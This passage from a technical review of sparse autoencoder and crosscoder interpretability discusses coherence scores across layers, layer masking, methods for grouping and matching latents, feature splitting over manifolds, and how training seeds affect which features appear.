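When a latent can read every layer, the decoder no longer tells us where its activation comes from. *fmxcoders* therefore uses two scores, one for the decoder and one for the latent's activation. *Norm coherence* is the sum of a latent's decoder lengths divided by the largest of them:

norm coherence = (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖dₙ‖) / max ‖dₗ‖

The measure is 1 if the latent contributes to a single layer and n if it contributes equally to all n layers. For example, if the lengths are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 in five layers and zero in the rest, the measure is 2.6.

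For *functional coherence*, the researchers set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, leave the others unchanged, and compute the latent's activation again. If z is the normal activation and z₍ₗ₎ is the activation without layer l, the latent's sensitivity to that layer is

Sₗ = average over tokens of |z − z₍ₗ₎| / (z + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score then has the same form as before:

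functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / max Sₗ

Suppose a feature appears as (1, 0) at eight layers, and a latent has the decoder vector (1, 0) at each of them. The latent's norm coherence is 8, but the encoder can still take the score from one, two or all eight layers. The table shows what happens on a token with the feature when all offsets are zero.

| Source of the score | Normal activation | Layer 3 set to zero | Layer 4 set to zero | Any other layer set to zero | Norm coherence | Functional coherence |
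|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Layers 3 and 4 equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| All eight layers equally | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

All three encoders give the same activation on every token, so their reconstructions and training loss are also identical. In each case, the feature is present at all eight layers. Functional coherence therefore describes how the dictionary reads the model, and a score of 1 does not mean that the feature exists at only one layer. In the weakly causal crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3, each latent can read only one layer, so every latent would score 1 even if its feature persisted through the whole model.

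*fmxcoders* reports both scores for crosscoders trained on eight neighbouring middle layers of Pythia-410M. Norm coherence averaged above 7 out of 8, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. These crosscoders use BatchTopK, so long decoder vectors incur no penalty. Neighbouring layers also hold similar vectors, so a latent that reads layer 10 can help reconstruct layers 9 and 11. We would therefore expect high norm coherence, and it is weak evidence of which layers the latent reads.

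The low functional coherence is harder to interpret. The latents may represent information that exists at only one or two layers, or they may detect persistent features at whichever layer makes them easiest to detect. Vector length probably also affects the score. Without per-layer normalisation, a layer with longer vectors contributes more if the encoder weights are equal. The result may therefore not apply to Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, which was normalised and had an L1 penalty.

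### Making latents read more layers

*fmxcoders* gives two causes for the low functional coherence. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for every layer, with nothing to connect them, and its loss does not penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. The paper proposes to address the first by building all the weights from shared parts, and the second by hiding random layers from the encoder during training.

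To share parts, the researchers treat the encoder weights as a three-way table, with one number for each dimension j, latent i and layer l. They treat the decoder weights the same way. In the simpler of two versions, each number is a sum over R building blocks:

E(j, i, l) = w₁(j) u₁(i) v₁(l) + w₂(j) u₂(i) v₂(l) + … + w_R(j) u_R(i) v_R(l)

Each block combines a direction w with a pattern v over the layers, and u(i) is the amount of that block in latent i. All latents use the same directions and patterns. The main experiments use a more flexible version, the tensor ring, in which the effect of a layer pattern can depend on the latent.

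*fmxcoders* describes these weights as low-rank, but the restriction is mild at full size. For Pythia-410M, the researchers chose 7,707 blocks to match the number of weights in a standard crosscoder. With 1,024 dimensions and eight layers, 8,192 blocks (one for each pair of dimension and layer) could reproduce any table exactly, so the factorised crosscoder can represent nearly everything a standard one can. If it performs better, the reason is probably how it trains, since changing one block affects many latents and layers at once. Cutting the number of weights to an eighth made the restriction much stronger, but functional coherence without masking stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1, and reconstruction got worse.

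The researchers mask layers by setting each layer's vector to zero with 5% probability, independently for every token and layer. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight original vectors. Suppose a latent should contribute a vector of length 1 to each layer. If it takes input from only one layer, masking that layer removes its contribution to all eight and adds a squared error of 8. This happens 5% of the time, so the average added error is 0.4. If the latent takes input equally from all eight layers, masking one of them lowers its activation by only an eighth, and the average added error is about 0.07.

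Making both changes roughly doubled average functional coherence on Pythia-410M, but neither change did so alone. *fmxcoders* explains that masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the weights of layers that a latent already uses. This can't be the whole reason, because training can adjust an active latent's encoder weights at every unmasked layer. A standard crosscoder might therefore also spread its latents across layers with longer training or other optimiser settings.

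The paper's examples from the factorised and masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B suggest that functional coherence is related to meaning. A latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and one for verbs of advocacy 7.1, while latents for digits and for closing braces scored 1.0. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all the examples. To examine whole dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate each latent from 0 to 1 on how much its strongest tokens share a meaning, and separately on how much they share a surface pattern such as punctuation. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface pattern, and as a surface latent in the reverse case.

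| Model | Semantic latents, standard crosscoder | Semantic latents, factorised and masked | Surface latents, standard crosscoder | Surface latents, factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rose 3- to 13-fold. But surface latents also became more common in three of the four models, and Pythia-410M gained far more surface latents (5,890) than semantic ones (1,196). Much of the improvement in that model was a drop in the number of latents that fell into neither category.

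### Whether higher functional coherence means better features

Masking trains the crosscoder for almost exactly what functional coherence measures. With eight layers and a masking probability of 5%, about 28% of training tokens have exactly one layer set to zero, as in the test. The higher score confirms that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the latents match features the model itself spreads over several layers.

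Masking might encourage latents to merge features. When a layer is hidden, the encoder has to infer its content from the other layers, and anything that tends to occur with that content helps. In the Icelandic fishing example, a latent that reads "Icelandic" at one layer and "fishing" at another would still work well when either layer is masked, and would have higher functional coherence, although it combines two concepts.

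The probing results give little reason to think that functional coherence makes latents useful. On Gemma 2 2B, factorisation alone raised the average F1 for picking out labelled properties from 51.2 to 81.9, but adding masking lowered it to 73.0. Masking lowered F1 by between 4.8 and 8.9 points on all four models. On Pythia-410M, the factorised crosscoder without masking scored 74.3, compared with 47.4 for the standard one, although functional coherence was about 2 in both, so the higher-scoring latents did not depend on more layers.

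The counts of semantic latents compare the standard crosscoder only with the version that has both factorisation and masking, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes. Since factorisation alone explains the gain in probing, it may explain much of the gain in semantic latents too. Rating the latents of the factorised crosscoder without masking would test this. Measuring how strongly functional coherence correlates with the semantic ratings across all the latents of one dictionary would also help, since the published examples come from the two extremes.

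Setting a layer to zero can skew the measurement, because zero is not a neutral input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a value inside a network. The replacement deletes information, but it can also distort later computation by supplying a value that fits a different input, or no real input. They tested replacements for the outputs of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant value had 11.1% of the effect of replacing it with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes zero as an arbitrary value and lists alternatives, such as the component's average or its value on a different input.

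Those experiments changed a model's components, not the input to a dictionary, so the 11.1% figure doesn't apply here. But the same problem can arise in a crosscoder. Suppose layer 1 adds 5 to a latent's score on every token, layer 2 adds 1 only when the feature is present, and the encoder's offset is −5. On a token with the feature, the activation is 5 + 1 − 5 = 1. Setting either layer's vector to zero reduces the activation to 0, so both layers have a sensitivity of 1 and functional coherence is 2. Yet layer 1 carries no information about the feature. Replacing its vector with the layer's average would leave the activation unchanged, and functional coherence would correctly be about 1.

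The error can also go the other way. If layer 1 adds −5 and the offset is 5, setting layer 1 to zero raises the activation from 1 to 6. The latent's sensitivity is then 5 for layer 1 and 1 for layer 2, which gives a functional coherence of 1.2. The latent appears to depend almost entirely on layer 1, even though that layer gives it no information. The test is also not equally fair to masked and standard crosscoders, because only masked ones are trained with such zeros.

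Inactive tokens could distort the score further, because the formula as written averages over all tokens and ε is only 10⁻⁸. For a latent that reads all eight layers equally and is active on one token in a thousand, the active tokens contribute 0.000125 to each layer's sensitivity. If setting layer 5 to zero switches the latent on for one inactive token in a million, with an activation of 0.01, that token adds 1 to layer 5's sensitivity. Functional coherence drops from 8 to almost exactly 1. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent is normally active would prevent this.

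The semantic ratings also have weaknesses. The instructions to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, give US states and cities as an example of shared meaning, and digits and closing braces as examples of a surface pattern. The paper's own examples of latents with high and low functional coherence include the same categories. The judge is also given mainly a list of tokens, with at most two short stretches of context. A latent that is active throughout legal contracts might fire on "the", "party" and a comma, and the judge could easily miss what they have in common. The ratings therefore favour latents for groups of related words over latents for the topic or structure of a longer text. *fmxcoders* acknowledges that cheap judges are not always reliable at separating meaning from grammar. The counts, like the paper's other main results, also come from single training runs.

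## Grouping the learned features

A dictionary with 65,536 latents is too large to read through, so researchers often sort the latents into groups and study those instead. To do this, they need a measure of how similar two latents are, and the choice of measure largely determines which groups they find.

Researchers can group latents by comparing their decoder vectors, which assumes that latents describing the same thing add similar directions to the reconstruction. They can also count how often two latents fire together, which assumes that related latents respond to the same text. A third method compares layer profiles and assumes that latents active at the same depth belong to the same stage of processing. Researchers can also train a separate SAE on each layer and match the latents of one dictionary to those of the next, which assumes that the dictionaries contain the same features in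 a different order.

Layer profiles alone are a weak basis for grouping latents. A latent for French and a latent for legal contracts may both be strongest at layers 6 to 10 and have nothing else in common. Profiles are better for coarse sorting, as when Lindsey and colleagues separated latents present before an MLP from those present only after it.

### Why two measures can give opposite groups

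Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 tokens through a dictionary. Latent A responds to contracts and latent B to numbered clauses. Each fires on 100 tokens, and they share 50 of these. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a) b(N − b))

Here m₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, m₀₀ the number on which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers on which only one does. The latents fire on a and b tokens in total, out of N. For A and B,

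φ = (50 × 9,850 − 50 × 50) / (100 × 9,900) ≈ 0.495

Latents C and D are two halves of one feature. A smaller dictionary would use a single latent for days of the week, but this one uses C for Monday to Friday and D for the weekend. Each fires on 100 tokens, and they never fire together:

φ = (0 × 9,800 − 100 × 100) / (100 × 9,900) ≈ −0.01

But C and D may have nearly parallel decoder vectors, because they describe almost the same thing. Clustering by phi groups A with B and separates C from D, while clustering by decoder vectors groups C with D and separates A from B. The table also includes two unrelated latents, E and F, which share one token by chance. The cosine similarities are assumed.

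| Pair | Shared tokens | Decoder cosine | Phi | Jaccard | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: different features in the same texts | 50 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.990 |
| C and D: halves of one feature | 0 | 0.9 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.980 |
| E and F: unrelated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.980 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. Simple matching is the share of all tokens on which the two latents agree, whether both fire or both are off. Sparse latents are off on nearly all tokens, so simple matching is close to 1 for every pair.

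Phi hardly distinguishes C and D from two unrelated latents, because −0.01 is the lowest value it can take for latents this rare. More data doesn't change that. Over ten million tokens, C and D would share about 1,000 tokens by chance. Finding none would be striking, but phi would still be −0.01.

The result also depends on what counts as firing together. The 10,000 tokens could be divided into 40 blocks of 250. If C and D both fire in the same five blocks, which contain event listings, and in no others, their phi over blocks is 1. Counting by block therefore groups the two halves together, but it also adds any other latents that respond to event listings.

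### Matching the dictionaries of different layers

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which matches latents between SAEs trained on different layers without running any text through the model. It looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared distance between the weights of paired latents. For vectors of length one, this is the same as maximising total cosine similarity.

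The one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity may not match every latent with its closest counterpart. Suppose layer 10 has latents P and Q, and layer 11 has latents R and S. The similarities are 0.9 for P and R, 0.8 for P and S, 0.85 for Q and R, and 0.1 for Q and S. Pairing P with R and Q with S gives a total of 1.0, while pairing P with S and Q with R gives 1.65. SAE Match therefore pairs P with S, although R is closer to P. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) drops the one-to-one rule and links each latent to its closest counterpart, so P and Q would both link to R, and nothing would link to S.

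Another difficulty is that residual stream vectors grow longer with depth. Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that set a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold, and these thresholds also grow with depth. Before matching, the researchers multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's threshold and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This rescaling leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder vector's length reflect the usual size of the latent's contribution, and it improved the matches.

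A language model judged the matches by comparing written descriptions of the paired latents and rating them as the same, possibly the same or different. It made about 1,600 comparisons, covering 100 chains of latents over 16 layers. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but the number rose after layer 10 of 26. For latents followed from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning faded gradually and remained significant for about five layers.

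The poor matches in early layers may be due more to the dictionaries than to the model. The average L0 varied between 59 and 141 over the first five SAEs, and choosing SAEs with more similar L0 values made the matched latents better at predicting the next layer's activations. Differences in L0 can't be the whole explanation, because L0 was steady from layer 5 but the descriptions still rarely agreed before layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents respond to more mixtures of unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

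Matching by weights will miss features whose directions change. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that the organisation of the residual stream may shift over several layers, so similar directions no longer imply similar meanings. Researchers can match latents by their activations instead. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) does this for image models, using the rank correlation between the activations of latents from separately trained SAEs. Matching by activations doesn't require stable directions, but researchers need enough data to estimate the correlations.

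A crosscoder makes such matches during training. A latent's decoder vectors all share one activation, so each latent is in effect a group of single-layer latents that needs no later matching. It can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers, which SAE Match would miss, but it can also merge "Icelandic" with "fishing", which SAE Match would probably keep apart. The crosscoder groups latents only across layers, so its latents for Monday and Tuesday remain separate.

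### Latents that fire in the same documents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether latents that fire together also have similar directions, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded which latents fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents by phi coefficient with spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities so that most of the strong links fall inside the groups.

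With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. All four of the other co-occurrence measures they tried, including Jaccard similarity and simple matching, also produced the cluster for code and mathematics.

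The clustering did not use the decoder vectors, so Li and colleagues used them as a separate check. They clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of these vectors and measured how far the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random directions.

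These numbers clearly show that co-firing and direction are related, but they don't measure how strongly. With thousands of latents, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The baseline is also no relationship at all, although we would already expect latents for similar text to have somewhat similar directions.

The choice of text could explain much of the pattern. The Pile is a mixture of collections such as code, scientific papers and chat logs, and the clusters follow these divisions closely. A corpus without code would probably not produce a code lobe. The number of lobes is also not a finding, because the researcher chooses how many clusters spectral clustering returns.

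SAE training could contribute too. Suppose every activation in a code document contains a common "code" direction. The SAE could represent this direction with a separate latent, or it could avoid using one by adding a little of the direction to the decoder vector of every latent specific to code. In the second case, the code latents would point in similar directions because they share that component. This is only a possibility, and Li and colleagues say they have not explored why the structure forms. Testing it would require controls that change the model or the training run instead of the labels.

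An unrelated property, such as word length, can also hide structure. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of vectors with the same difference, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern, which would indicate a common direction from country to capital. Their first search among SAE latents found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, they traced part of the problem to word length, because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. The groups became much clearer when the researchers removed such distracting directions, but this required word pairs with known relations.

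Finer groupings depend even more on the researcher's choices. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the mutual information between pairs of latents, keeps the top 1% of pairs and divides the resulting network into communities. Dropping communities with fewer than four latents leaves 814 clusters. Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs always produces some links, even between latents that are barely related. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also groups latents by co-firing but considers only those that fire rarely, because removing frequently firing latents made the model's output incoherent in preliminary experiments. The modules therefore exclude latents that seem necessary for coherent output.

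### Circles among similar directions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered latents by their decoder vectors to find features that need more than one dimension. They reasoned that an SAE would use many latents with similar directions to cover such a feature.

They divided about 25,000 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a cluster. They then reconstructed activations using only the latents in one cluster and plotted the results along their principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in separate clusters, each in order around a circle. They found the days and months again in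 layer 8 of Mistral, where "winter" fell between December and January.

A feature that looks two-dimensional in a plot may be two separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, form a plane, but each varies largely independently of the other, so they are better described as two features. Engels and colleagues therefore scored how far each cluster could be divided into independent parts, or into parts that are not active together. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th for being hard to divide in these ways. When the scores were combined differently, the months fell to 105th.

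These ranks compare the clusters only with one another. A rough calculation suggests that chance can't explain the order of the months. Ignoring direction, twelve points can be arranged around a circle in 11!/2 orders, or about 20 million, and only one matches the calendar. Seven days have only 360 possible orders. The circles are real, but they seem to be rare, or at least hard to recognise. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by hand, and say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples.

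Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but can't reliably calculate with it, answering only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

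One of these tests covers more than one layer. Engels and colleagues measured how far an intervention at layer 8 of Mistral lowered the score of the original answer relative to the new one. The average difference was −2.01 with the plane found by clustering SAE latents and −2.58 with a probe trained to find the circle. When they applied both to layer 6, two layers away from where the SAE was trained, the plane still worked, giving −2.32, but the probe gave 0.029 and so had stopped working.

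### When one feature becomes many latents

A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The smallest had one latent for weekdays. The one with 49,152 latents had some for individual days and others for several days at once. The smallest SAE's weekday latent pointed in roughly the same direction as the average of the individual-day latents.

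A wider dictionary also contains new features. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart (a latent with cosine similarity above 0.7) in the smallest SAE. Adding these to the smallest SAE one at a time lowered its reconstruction error in 628 cases. Of the 879 latents with a counterpart, 598 raised the error when added, because the smaller SAE already represented the same features. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary.

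*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some latents in larger SAEs closely resemble several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine the smaller SAE's latents. If so, splitting does not produce a tree in which each broad latent divides into narrower ones, because a combined latent would belong to several branches at once.

A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a line for temperature or a circle for the time of year. An SAE can cover the shape with many latents, each firing on a small part of it. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten latents on points from a plain circle. The latents spread out around the circle, but their positions depended on the random start. Two runs reached almost the same sparsity loss, 1.27 and 1.28, with their latents at different angles. Together the latents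 describe one object in the data, the circle, but its division into individual latents is a product of the method.

This is less true of the days of the week, because the model's activations cluster around seven points on the circle. So a latent for Tuesday corresponds to something in the model, even if Tuesday is also part of a larger feature.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why an SAE might spend many latents on one shape. They treat training as a decision about how many latents n to give each feature. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ), training minimises

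p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Suppose a common circular feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.01. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Using that latent for a new feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 might lower the loss on those tokens by 0.9, but the average would fall by only 0.00009. The SAE therefore reduces its loss more by using the latent to divide the circle again. In one simulation with a single manifold among many simple features, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

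Whether this happens in real models is an open question. When Michaud and colleagues varied the strength of their artificial features as well as the position, extra latents soon stopped helping. The circles Engels and colleagues found also vary in strength, which is a reason to expect less extreme splitting.

There is better evidence that real SAEs divide manifolds to some extent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape and fire together on every point. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and rarely fires with the others. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group describes the shape.

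The real SAEs mostly showed dilution. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents to the reconstruction of a manifold, the explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year.

An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE's results depend on k, the number of latents that can be active at once. The data contained 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, and the SAEs had 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about four. The shapes shattered at lower values of k and became diluted at higher ones. The shapes were the same throughout, so a researcher comparing these dictionaries could mistake a change in k for a change in the model.

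*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for redundancy in published SAEs by clustering their decoder vectors. It divides the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. But even unrelated latents would give a ratio above 1, because the measure ignores 20% of the variance. For example, ten decoder vectors at right angles need eight components, which gives a ratio of 1.25. The clusters seem to contain some redundancy, but less than the ratios suggest.

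### Recovering a divided feature

If several latents cover one manifold, a grouping method should be able to reunite them. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Decoder cosine did not separate the manifolds. The best measures were the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the couplings of an *Ising model*, a statistical model borrowed from physics:

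p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

Each s is +1 if a latent fires and −1 if it doesn't. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for the others. A strongly negative J also counts as a link, so the method can group latents that tend not to fire together, such as C and D in the earlier example, which phi alone would not group.

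The failure of decoder cosine seems to conflict with the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found with it. The results may differ because the studies compared different numbers of latents. Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. That is high enough for the rule used for Mistral to link all seven in a chain, even though the most distant pairs have a similarity of −0.90. Three evenly spaced directions have a similarity of −0.5, so the rule doesn't link them. Bhalla and colleagues' test also covered only nine latents, so it is weak evidence about larger clusters.

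When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. The couplings also can't distinguish the model's organisation from patterns in the text. They remove indirect links, where two latents fire together only because both accompany a third. But if Icelandic texts are always about fishing, the latents for Icelandic and fishing will have a strong direct coupling.

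### What is known about pooled dictionaries

None of the main findings about groups comes from a dictionary trained on several layers together.

| Study | Where the SAEs were trained | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Latents that fire in the same documents tend to have similar directions |
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Some clusters of similar directions form circles |
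| Bussmann and Leask | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | Larger dictionaries split some features and add others |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Many overlapping latents cover one manifold |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, a separate SAE for each layer | Matched latents keep similar meanings for about five layers |

Nobody appears to have published results from applying the clustering methods of Li and colleagues or Engels and colleagues to a multi-layer SAE or a crosscoder. Li and colleagues compared separate SAEs at different depths and found that the decoder vectors were most concentrated in a few directions at the middle layers, but this doesn't show whether any group of features persists from one layer to another.

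To repeat the work on a multi-layer SAE, researchers would have to decide what counts as firing together. Suppose two unrelated latents in a 12-layer model fire only at layer 3, each on 100 of 10,000 tokens. On average, they would share one token by chance. If the researchers count all 120,000 vectors together, the expected overlap is only 100 × 100 / 120,000 = 0.083 vectors, so the two latents seem to fire together 12 times as often as expected. A clustering method could then group latents by depth, and the groups could look like sets of related concepts. Counting shared vectors separately within each layer avoids this problem.

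But counting how often latents fire together within each layer would miss a feature that rotates across layers, because its latents fire at different layers. Counting by token would group those latents, but it would also group "Icelandic" with "fishing", as a crosscoder does.

Crosscoders avoid the problem of counting because each latent has one activation per token, but their directions are harder to compare. The obvious measure, the cosine similarity of two latents' concatenated decoder vectors, mixes similarity of direction with similarity of layer profile. For example, if one latent contributes only to layers 1 to 6 and another only to layers 7 to 12, their similarity is exactly zero, whatever their directions.

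Cosine similarities between latents give some indirect evidence about splitting in pooled dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues expect latents that densely cover a low-dimensional manifold to have neighbours with a cosine similarity close to 1. Lawson and colleagues found average similarities that were all below 0.3 in their multi-layer SAEs, so most latents there can't belong to densely covered manifolds, though a minority still could.

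## Testing whether the method produced the pattern

A convincing layer profile or group of latents may still depend on the random start, one dominant direction in the activations, the sparsity rule or the text. Researchers can check each possibility by changing that factor alone and measuring the pattern again. Changing the random seed is the simplest place to start, because a pattern that disappears with a new seed needs no further explanation.

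### Repeating the training with new seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

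Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

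Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These percentages cannot be compared with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

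Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for the unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to concern spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, but in only 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8% at ten billion tokens.

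The unstable latents did not reappear individually, but together they covered mostly the same directions in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of the unstable decoder vectors in one run and found that they described the unstable vectors of other runs well. Some overlap is inevitable, because these vectors are spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and even two unrelated sets that large would overlap. An experiment with artificial data shows more clearly what may be happening. It used 80 features with generic directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 features confined to a single plane. Latents for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run divided the plane differently, much as SAEs trained on a circle place their latents at different angles.

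If a group of latents reappears across runs only as a set of directions, the set may reflect the model, but there is weaker evidence that the number of latents in it and their individual meanings do.

SAE latents also depend on the random seed more at some depths than at others, which can be mistaken for a property of the model. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds shared 30% of their latents at layer 3, 63% at layer 12 and 65% at layer 23. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues also found more stable latents at later layers, and most matches between neighbouring layers involved stable latents. Unstable latents may therefore partly explain the poor matches that Balagansky and colleagues and Cho and colleagues found between early layers.

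A match between layers can also be misleadingly good. The developers of Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it used the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAEs from this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. SAEs that start with identical weights and train on similar vectors may keep latents in common that SAEs with different starting weights would not share. Repeating the matching on SAEs trained with a different seed for each layer would test this.

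A pooled dictionary needs no matching between layers, but the random seed used to train it can still influence which features it merges or splits. The whole analysis, including the layer profiles and the grouping, therefore has to be repeated with new seeds. This still cannot reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way.

### Why a dictionary can settle on the wrong latents

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers an explanation for such failures. It assumes that activations are sums of sparse feature directions and works out where training can stop. The theory covers crosscoders as well as SAEs.

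Its smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, of which TopK keeps one. The features are so rare that they almost never occur together. A good dictionary has one latent for each feature. But suppose the first latent fires with an activation of 1 for both features and has the decoder vector (½, ½), while the second latent is dead. The dictionary then returns (½, ½) for either feature, with a squared error of ½ each time. Changing only the decoder vector does not reduce the average error, because (½, ½) is already the average of the two targets, and neither does changing only the first latent's activations, because 1 is already the best activation for this decoder vector. The dead latent gets no gradient, so training stalls at a *spurious minimum*.

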